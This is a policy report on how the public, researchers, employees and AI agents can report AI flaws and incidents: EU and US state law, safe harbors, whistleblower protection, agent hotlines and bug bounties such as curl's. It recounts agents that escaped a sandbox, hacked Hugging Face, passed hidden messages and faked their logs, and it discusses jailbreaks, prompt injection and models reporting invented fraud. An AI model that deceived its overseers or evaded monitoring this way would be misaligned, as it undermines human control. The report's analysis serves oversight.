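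In both states the agency must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. Neither law requires the agency to reply to a member of the public. The reports are exempt from the states' public records laws, so a journalist can't use those laws to find out what people have sent. A report from the public could therefore go unread without anyone outside the agency knowing. New York's law expressly gives nobody a right to sue over violations.

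State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports to the legislature, lists the state's first annual summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027 and shows nothing filed so far. New York's first is due a year later. The summaries need only cover incidents the agency has reviewed, so they may not show how many public reports arrived or how many were worthless. No figures for the EU's forms are public either, so any claim about whether opening these channels to everyone has flooded them is a guess.

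### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

In August 2026 California legislators held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the Office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

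Officials could reach this view by applying the definition. The agents did not steal model weights, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but that counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury.

Deception is the closest fit. Mission Local cites an investigation by METR, which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. However, California's law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. In *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the public broadcaster KQED interprets this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That seems debatable, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Even if the exclusion did not apply, anyone reporting the incident would have had to show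 that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. In a separate case, OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this event doesn't obviously meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and there was no clear sign of serious harm to property. The Commission is examining the report anyway. Hennis also notes that under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some encouragement to report doubtful cases.

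Despite the missed report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach, but only after the companies had made it public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had decided to keep quiet, SB 53 would not have brought it to his attention.

There are good reasons to set a high threshold for developers. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so it needs to know which incidents it must report. A lower threshold might also lead developers to file many defensive reports about trivial faults. But the laws don't punish members of the public for staying silent, and the agencies may already leave the public's reports unread. Applying the same definition to the public saves little work and implies that people with evidence of a smaller incident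 shouldn't report it.

GovAI wants companies' duty to report to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would be a large change, and companies would probably resist it. Letting the public report the same kinds of events would be a much smaller change, because only the people who maintain the reporting form would have a new duty.

### The Federal Trade Commission's complaint form

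Anyone can report a bad business practice to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. People report through an online form and choose how much personal information to give. The FTC looks for patterns in the reports and stores them in a database that other law enforcement bodies can search. It doesn't resolve individual complaints, and it doesn't have to investigate a report or give the sender a decision.

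The FTC's complaint form is the easiest of these channels to use, but it may not be the best place for a warning about AI. The agency receives millions of reports a year, a large share of them about scams and identity theft, and a single report of a chatbot behaving oddly is unlikely to stand out. The FTC's main power is over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises parental alerts that don't work may have deceived its customers. It is less clear what the FTC could do about a company that made no promises and released a model with a dangerous capability.

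### One flaw, five people who want to report it

Suppose a general-purpose model becomes less cautious as conversations get longer. After an hour, it tells people who describe the symptoms of a heart attack to rest and see a doctor in the morning. The developer, a large Californian company, uses the model in its own chatbot and licenses it to other businesses, including a German firm with an app for people who care for elderly relatives. The developer found the problem in tests months ago. It hasn't told the firms that build on the model, although its documentation for them is supposed to describe the model's limitations.

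Five parties want to report this. A user in Spain followed the advice and now has permanent heart damage. A researcher has reproduced the problem in 300 test conversations. The German firm has found it in its logs, an employee of the developer has seen the test results, and a campaign group has collected accounts from worried users. The table covers complaints about the developer and leaves out any rules on where a filer must live.

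| Channel | Injured user | Researcher | Downstream provider | Employee | Campaign group | Does this flaw qualify? | Anonymous? | Answer owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general form (Article 85) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | Reference number; notice if outside remit |
| EU downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Reference number; notice if ineligible |
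| EU scientific panel (Article 90) | No | No | No | No | No | Possibly | Not applicable | Prompt decision on an alert from the panel |
| EU whistleblower tool | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Progress updates |
| California (SB 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Law requires no name | None |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Law requires no name | None |
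| FTC form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer misled or unfairly harmed consumers | Yes | None |

The injured user may file a complaint almost anywhere but has little to allege. Under Article 85, the user must point to a breach of the rules for AI systems. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, but careless medical advice from a general chatbot isn't obviously one of them. The clearest breach is the developer's failure to tell firms that build on its model about a known limitation. That comes under Article 53, so only the German firm can formally complain about it. The firm therefore has a better complaint than the user with heart damage, even though it may have lost nothing.

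Neither state law helps the user. The injury is bodily, but it didn't result from stolen weights or a model escaping control, and one injury is not a catastrophe. More victims would probably make no difference, because ordinary product failures can kill many people without meeting the definition of a catastrophe. If 60 people died after following the same advice, their deaths would not have come from a single incident, and the advice would not have involved a weapon, a cyberattack or any of the other listed kinds of conduct.

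The researcher and the campaign group are in the same position as the user, but with more evidence and no injury. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, confirms that public interest organisations may use the EU's general form. The researcher and the group might do best to give their evidence to the German firm and hope that it files. This could work, but it leaves the decision to a business that depends on the developer for its main product.

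The employee has the most useful evidence, since the test results show what the developer knew and when. The employee could submit these results anonymously through the EU's whistleblower tool, which is open to people with a professional connection to the developer, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The researcher could probably use it too if they had tested the model under a contract with the developer.

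Four of the seven channels in the table would accept all five reporters, but only one of those four, the FTC's, seems likely to cover the flaw. A better test of a channel's openness than who may file is whether someone who noticed a danger it ought to catch could describe that danger in terms the recipient would accept.

The recipient's lawyers will eventually have to decide whether a rule applies, but the reporter doesn't need to. The form could ask for the facts and accept "don't know" as an answer to who made the model or whether it was in internal use. The user in Spain could complete that form, and so could Hugging Face on the day it published its account.

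## Protecting researchers and employees who report

A researcher who runs 300 test conversations with a chatbot may have broken its terms of service, and an employee who copies internal test results may have broken a confidentiality agreement. Some channels would accept reports from both. But the developer could sue the researcher or close their account, and it could fire the employee, so either might reasonably keep quiet.

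### What an outside researcher risks

Researchers face the heaviest penalties under computer misuse laws. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. Someone who only types questions into their own account probably has little to fear. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the ban on exceeding authorised access covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts a person may enter. The law is less clear about a researcher who persuades an AI agent to open a stranger's files to prove that it would.

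Copyright law adds a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical protections that control access to copyrighted works, even if they copy nothing. Software is a copyrighted work, and a model's safeguards might count as one of these protections, so a researcher who uses a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) could worry about breaking this law.

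According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), leading developers' terms of service prohibited outside safety research. Researchers were not allowed, for example, to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to find out whether the models threatened US national security. A company would seldom gain much by suing for breach of contract over a few test prompts, but it could use the breach as a reason to suspend the researcher's account.

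Account suspension is the most likely penalty, because it costs the company almost nothing and doesn't require going to court. The film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Southen says the company banned him after he reported his first results and again after he opened a new account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that only account holders can see what these systems produce. A researcher who loses an account can't finish the test or check whether the company has fixed the flaw.

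A safe harbor can deal with much of this, but a company can only give up its own rights.

| Risk | Who can act on it | What the company can promise | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-misuse law | Prosecutors, the company, other affected companies | To treat the testing as authorised and not to sue | Testing that goes further than the company authorised; claims by others |
| Copyright law | Prosecutors, the company, other rights holders | To permit the bypassing of its own safeguards | Claims over protections that belong to others |
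| Terms of service | The company | To waive the terms that forbid testing | The terms of any other supplier involved |
| Account suspension | The company | Not to suspend, or to restore accounts on appeal | Automatic suspension before anyone reads the appeal |

### The 2024 proposal and the government's response

In March 2024 Longpre, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, developers would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and followed disclosure rules. The technical one would protect accounts used for research, either by letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for the researchers or by giving them a proper appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

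The proposal came with a survey of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors only for security research, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman and colleagues wrote that several companies did not intend to change their policies until the government required them to.

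The US government has done little to protect researchers who report flaws in AI models. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. This removed much of the fear of prison for people who look for ordinary software vulnerabilities. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also may not cover much AI research, a doubt that Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, raised in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, it is a serious flaw if a chatbot gives worse medical advice after an hour, but it is hard to call that a security vulnerability.

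Researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201 for research into bias, safety and trustworthiness in AI. The US Copyright Office considers such requests every three years. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported this one, but the Office recommended refusing it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, did so in October 2024. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but concluded that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law.

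That disappointed the researchers, but the reasoning is fairly persuasive. An exemption would not have restored Southen's account, and Klyman and colleagues had warned that it would not be enough because researchers would still be subject to other laws. If the main obstacles are contracts and account suspensions, developers can remove them without waiting for Congress.

### HackerOne's framework

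On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for companies to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It covers tests of how an AI system behaves, including unwanted outputs and ways around its safeguards. A separate, older promise covers conventional security research, and a company can adopt either one or both. A company that adopts it agrees to

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
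- take no legal action over it
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it
- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

To act in good faith, a researcher must test in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make systems safer. Extortion does not qualify. HackerOne adds that protection should apply by default, without requiring researchers to accept special terms first, and that a company may not withdraw it afterwards. A company also may not decide alone that someone acted in bad faith, which addresses one of the complaints in the 2024 survey.

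That answer doesn't help much, though, because nobody else decides either. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices and standards. Those might settle a dispute over whether someone downloaded too much data, but they would help less in deciding whether 300 fake conversations with a medical chatbot were reasonable, since AI testing has few settled practices. A designer who wants this condition to have any effect should name an arbitrator.

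The promise also covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose the German firm with the app for carers adopted it. A researcher could then test the app without fear of the firm, but the Californian developer whose model runs inside the app has made no such promise. The firm would have to support the researcher if the developer sued, but it could not make the developer restore a suspended account.

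HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbor. A customer hasn't necessarily adopted it, because it is optional, whereas the older safe harbor for ordinary software is on by default for new programmes. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check for it before they start work.

### What the leading developers offer

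OpenAI and Anthropic offer partial protection. No leading developer is known to protect everyone who tests its public models for safety in good faith.

OpenAI's disclosure policy protects people who follow its rules when looking for security vulnerabilities. For broader testing of its models, OpenAI runs a network of outside testers whom it selects from applicants. According to CyberScoop, the company commissions the work and chooses who does it, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme for safety and misuse.

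Anthropic's policy is open to anyone who follows it, but it too is mainly about security. Researchers must test solely to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than necessary to prove it exists. They must also notify Anthropic before telling the public or any third party. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

The notice requirement is reasonable for a vulnerability that criminals could exploit the next day. But a regulator is also a third party, so a researcher who wrote to the EU's AI Office without first telling Anthropic might lose the company's protection if the policy is read literally. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts reports to public authorities, and any company that copies the policy should include the same exemption.

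### Protecting approved people or approved conduct

A developer can protect people it has approved in advance, as OpenAI does with its network of testers, or anyone who follows its rules, as in HackerOne's framework.

Credentials have an advantage when the testing itself is dangerous. A researcher who tries to get instructions for making a pathogen looks the same in the company's logs as someone who wants to make one. If the company knows who the researcher is, its staff can leave the account open and may be willing to switch off some safeguards so that the test reveals more. They would find this much harder to do for a stranger, and the model may have given out the instructions before the stranger's good faith is clear.

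Requiring approval lets the company choose its critics. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers posed as 13-year-olds on ordinary accounts and found that parental alerts were missing. If they had needed OpenAI's approval, the company would have known about the test in advance and could have refused it or offered a narrower one. Even a company that doesn't want to hide anything will tend to approve people it already knows. Klyman and colleagues say that labs with direct connections to the companies do much of the current research, while thousands of less connected researchers may not want to take the risk. Credentials also don't help someone who finds a flaw by accident and wants to confirm it before reporting it.

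Protection based on conduct covers all these people. It excludes attackers who steal data or keep a flaw secret to sell it, even if they claim to be researchers when caught. Some surely would, which is the usual objection to this approach, and software companies have faced this problem for years. A stronger objection is that conduct is judged only after the test, which is too late if the test has produced something dangerous.

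Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This goes too far, because a published jailbreak might help an amateur even if a hostile government may not need it. The rules should therefore require private reporting first for flaws of this kind. A safe harbor also should not oblige a company to let every request through, since a model can refuse to answer without the company banning the person who asked.

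The two approaches work better together. Protection from lawsuits and bans should depend on conduct, because the people who notice flaws are too varied for anyone to approve in advance. Special access, such as to a model with its safeguards off, should depend on credentials. It would help if a university or another independent body checked those credentials, as the 2024 proposal suggested, so that a company could not exclude researchers just because they had embarrassed it before.

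### What the law offers employees

Employees who report risk losing more than an account. They also usually know things that only a few colleagues know, so the company may be able to guess who sent an anonymous report.

The EU's whistleblower tool tries to reduce this risk by giving each reporter a secure inbox, where they can answer the AI Office's questions without revealing who they are. With an ordinary anonymous letter, the recipient often lacks one fact they need and has no way to ask for it. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three members of staff receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share anything that identifies them. The Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven days and giving feedback within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, advised on the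 tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, and it says it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

The tool opened in November 2025, but the EU's ban on retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act began to apply only on 2 August 2026. AIWI argued that some reporters were already protected, because the same ban covered breaches of product safety law. Reporters need reasonable grounds, rather than proof, to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it may have shown a breach. The ban applies to people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but EU law won't stop her company from firing her if it works out who she is.

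California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates.

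These strong protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, nor is a salesperson who overhears something alarming. The danger must also be catastrophic in the sense described earlier, so the law would probably not protect an employee who reported that a chatbot tells people with heart attack symptoms to wait until morning. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but they need reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law.

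New York is more open to reports from AI workers. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James urged them to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. The invitation covers any worker with relevant inside knowledge (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)). The office wants reports of possible violations of data security, privacy, hacking and fraud laws and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act. In November James announced a unit for AI safety enforcement, scams and privacy (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026)), so people with more expertise may now read AI reports.

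Unlike a portal, New York's labour law protects against dismissal. It covers employees, former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't catastrophic. They must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when they reasonably fear that the employer will destroy evidence.

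| | EU whistleblower tool | California SB 53 | New York portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with a professional connection to the developer | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Any worker with inside knowledge |
| Subject | Breaches of the AI Act and other dangers to rights, health or public trust | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Unsafe or illegal practices |
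| Anonymous? | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, inside the largest developers | Yes |
| Answer owed | Receipt in 7 days, feedback in 3 to 6 months | Monthly updates from the internal channel | None announced |
| Protection from retaliation | Since August 2026, for contracts under EU law | Yes, for this group | From state labour law |

Anonymity can also weaken an employee's legal protection. To win a retaliation case, she generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had reported something. If she reported anonymously, the company can say it had no idea, and she may have trouble proving otherwise. A reporting channel can help by giving every reporter a dated receipt that she can later choose to reveal. The receipt would prove that she reported before the company dismissed her, though not that the company knew.

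### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it didn't say publicly what the information was. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

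Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

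Both accounts could be partly right. Someone can break a sensible rule while sharing information for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened here without knowing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated similar cases. There is also no public sign that the three had used a whistleblower channel, so this is not a clear case of retaliation for a formal report.

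Even if SB 53 applied to these researchers, it probably would not have protected them had they told METR about a catastrophic danger, because METR is not an attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. This is a gap in the law, since an evaluator whom the company has invited in may be the outsider best able to understand such a warning.

One insider in AIWI's survey wanted a channel where sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". A company that brings in an outside evaluator could provide this by writing down, before the work starts, what staff may tell the evaluator and who decides doubtful cases. It should also promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Lawmakers could extend whistleblower protection to disclosures made to independent evaluators, but they would have to define the term carefully because a loose definition might include anyone with a consultancy.

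### Reports from AI agents

In September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* reported that two new hotlines let AI agents flag suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also runs a hotline for AIs. Agents that can browse the web can contact him through the hotline's website, and he asks humans not to use it.

Greenblatt publishes encryption keys so that agents can send him messages only he can read. He posts the same keys in several places and warns agents not to trust them if the copies don't match. This protects agents from impostors who set up fake hotlines, but it doesn't protect Greenblatt from people posing as agents, because anyone can use a public key, including a bored student or a company's competitor.

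There is a reasonable case for such a hotline. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages on a shared server, and another agent working there might have seen those messages before any human did. Agents also read far more logs and code than people have time to. Some models seem willing to report what they find. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes an experiment in which the programmer Simon Willison gave models evidence of fraud and an email tool. Willison concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it to the authorities.

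The fraud in that test was invented, however, so the models were willing to accuse people based on fabricated documents. An attacker could plant similar documents to provoke a false report. Even without an attacker, an agent may lack the context that would show an odd event to be innocent. Strange Attractor's *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes guidance for such cases and gives the example of an assistant that notices someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". The change could be an attempt to hide a failure or routine maintenance. A colleague could find out by asking, but an agent that writes to an outside hotline may never learn the answer.

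At this scale, even a small error rate can produce far more false reports than true ones. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, and 10 of them involve real misconduct that another agent could see. If agents report 9 of those 10, and wrongly report one in every thousand of the other tasks, the hotline gets about 1,000 false reports and 9 true ones. A thousand copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake, so their reports of the same event should count as closer to one report than to a thousand.

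The sender's identity and motive are also uncertain. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* prints a message whose sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude model, with no person operating it, and said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. If this account is true, the sender had a reason to contact strangers that was unrelated to security. Otherwise, a person wrote the message or told a model what to write.

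Recipients should therefore treat an agent's report as a lead. If it points to a public web page, a log entry or a file that a human can check, the recipient should check it, and the result doesn't depend on who sent the tip. If it contains only the agent's opinion that something is wrong, it probably isn't enough to justify accusing anyone. An absence of reports is even weaker evidence, since agents may not notice misconduct by other agents or may be taking part in it.

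An agent that sends company files to an outside hotline may also be leaking confidential data and acting outside its task, which is behaviour the hotlines are meant to catch. Developers could avoid most of this by giving agents an internal address read by staff outside the project. Outside hotlines would still be useful when the company itself is the problem, but an agent should send them as little as possible, such as the location of the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

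## Bug bounties and what payment does to the quality of reports

A bug bounty attracts skilled people who would otherwise work on something else, but it also attracts people who send in unchecked reports and hope that one pays. AI has made such reports very easy to write. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used free software tool, stopped paying for reports. In October Google stopped accepting some reports about its open-source code.

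### From submission to payment

Anthropic, for example, runs a bounty for ordinary security vulnerabilities. Under its May 2026 policy, a researcher tests from accounts with a special email address, so that the company can recognise them, and submits a report on one vulnerability with a working demonstration. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and tries to reproduce the problem. If its staff succeed and agree that it is a vulnerability, the company works on a fix and pays the researcher. It does not pay for reports that lack the detail its staff need to reproduce the problem.

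When several people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid. This saves the company from paying twice, but it encourages people to file quickly, which leaves less time for checking. Anthropic limits the problem by paying for the first report only if its staff can fully reproduce it. It may also close AI-written reports without paying if they are false or purely theoretical.

A bounty open to the public has more people looking for flaws. A bounty with selected participants gets fewer reports, but its organisers can trust those people with material too dangerous to publish, such as test questions about pathogens. Payment also brings restrictions that an unpaid channel could avoid. Anthropic's policy excludes residents of countries under US sanctions, and Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's bounty forms don't allow anonymous reports.

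The owner must also decide which flaws count, what participants may say in public and who judges whether a report is valid. All three AI companies judge the reports they would have to pay for, which gives them a reason to reject them. But the best researchers would probably stop taking part if a company treated them unfairly.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoint of OpenAI's reward range for security flaws of medium severity or above recently rose more than fourfold on average. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT or another core product can now earn up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. Some of the bonus money depends on the quality of the report, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix the bug.

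Since March 2026 OpenAI has also had a public bounty for safety problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) lists harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways of evading account restrictions. It also lists prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, but the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The program doesn't cover jailbreaks. The rewards appear to be much smaller than those for security vulnerabilities, since a news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, gives a maximum of $7,500.

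OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of test questions. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer five questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 and gives participants free access to a model for testing.

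Both programmes require researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that could help someone make a pathogen, but a participant who thinks the fix is inadequate has no clear way to warn anyone else. An exemption for reports to public authorities would help too.

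Google has rewarded reports of some AI flaws since 2023 and launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025. The highest reward is $20,000, for attacks on a flagship product that change a victim's account or data (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Multipliers for good reports can raise it to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). The programme excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues", in which the model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Google asks people to report these through feedback buttons in its products. Google is less strict about publication than the biology programmes are. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence", though researchers who want a reward must give Google time to fix the flaw.

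### Dangers that earn no reward

The table applies these rules to seven things an outsider might find. Some entries are guesses about how a company would interpret its own rules.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page that makes an AI agent leak a user's private data | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Possibly | Yes |
| One technique that unlocks detailed answers about many biological threats | Yes, for approved participants | Yes, for approved participants | No |
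| A jailbreak that works for only one dangerous question | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| A safety feature that sometimes fails, such as a parental alert | Case by case | No | No |
| Medical advice that gets worse after an hour | Case by case | No | No |
| A small bias against women in ranking job applicants | Unlikely | No | No |
| Flattery that affects millions of users slightly | Unlikely | No | No |

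Bounties mostly pay for attacks, but the last four findings involve a model or product behaving badly in ordinary use, with no attacker. OpenAI's safety bounty might cover some of them, because the company may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific, practical fix. A missing parental alert could qualify, but a hiring bias that shows up only across thousands of applications probably couldn't, because harm to any single user is hard to demonstrate and the fix may be to retrain the model.

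Companies have sensible reasons for these exclusions. Brown and Jaycox explain that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters if only the first reporter gets paid. And because a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, a company could pay for them for years without making its model much safer.

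An AI model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a reviewer who fails to reproduce a problem may not know whether the report is wrong or the problem is rare. If a bad answer appears once in every 100 tries, a reviewer who tries 100 times still has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it, and would need about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it appears half the time, five tries are enough for that. OpenAI's threshold for prompt injection therefore saves its reviewers a lot of work. But in a product with 40 million users who each have one conversation a day, a problem that appears once in 100 conversations would reach 400,000 people a day.

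These are much stronger reasons for not paying for a report than for not accepting it. All three companies accept unpaid reports of bad model behaviour. Google takes them through its feedback buttons, Anthropic by email, and OpenAI through a separate form for harmful content. But because of the exclusions, researchers who need the money will look for hijacked agents and leave bias and bad medical advice to people who can afford to work for free.

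### How curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the strain of handling its security reports in *The pressure* (2026). He has written about those reports for years, which makes curl one of the few cases where outsiders can follow what happened before and after the money stopped.

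The curl bounty began in April 2019 on the HackerOne platform, with money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a project that funds rewards for finding flaws in open-source software. By January 2026 the curl bounty had paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg says it clearly made curl better. In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports were real.

The confirmation rate fell below 5 percent in 2025. Stenberg blamed a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist, along with worse reports from humans, whom AI had presumably misled. He also felt that more reporters were acting in bad faith, arguing at length that some small finding was critical but rarely helping to fix it.

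The average reward was about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so at a 5 percent confirmation rate a report earned less than $60 on average. That is poor pay for days of reading code, but good pay for the few minutes it takes to ask a chatbot to find a vulnerability and paste in the answer. The sender also lost almost nothing if the report was wrong.

Stenberg considered charging a small fee to submit reports. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would make more work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings. Instead, curl ended all rewards on 31 January 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers share code.

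The number of reports dropped sharply. But GitHub's reporting tool suited the team badly. They couldn't publish invalid reports or label AI-written ones, for example, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. At about the same time, the reports became much better and increasingly frequent. By the middle of the year curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg expected 30 published vulnerabilities before the end of June and at least 60 by the end of the year.

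The table gives rough annual totals based on these statements, assuming that the old confirmation rate of 15 percent still applied in 2024 and that the mid-2026 pace held throughout 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | About 80 | About 185 | About 370 |
| Confirmed | About 12 | Fewer than 10 | About 60 |
| Not confirmed | About 70 | More than 175 | About 310 |
| Confirmation rate | 15% | Under 5% | About 16% |

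On these estimates the confirmation rate recovered completely, yet the team received more wrong reports than in its worst year. The wrong reports of 2026 were probably of a different kind. Stenberg describes AI tools that try strange combinations of curl's options, which no real application would use, until something unexpected happens. Someone still has to read each report to recognize that it describes such a case.

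### When accurate reports are the problem

True reports take longer to handle than false ones because the team must verify the bug, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and publish an explanation. Halfway through one release cycle, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting, a record for the project. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

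Most of the flaws were minor, but on 15 September Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's scanning tool to report one of the worst in a long time. The flaw could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Nobody had offered a reward for it, but Tong works for a company with its own reasons to look for such flaws, so the case is weak evidence about whether independent researchers will keep working without pay.

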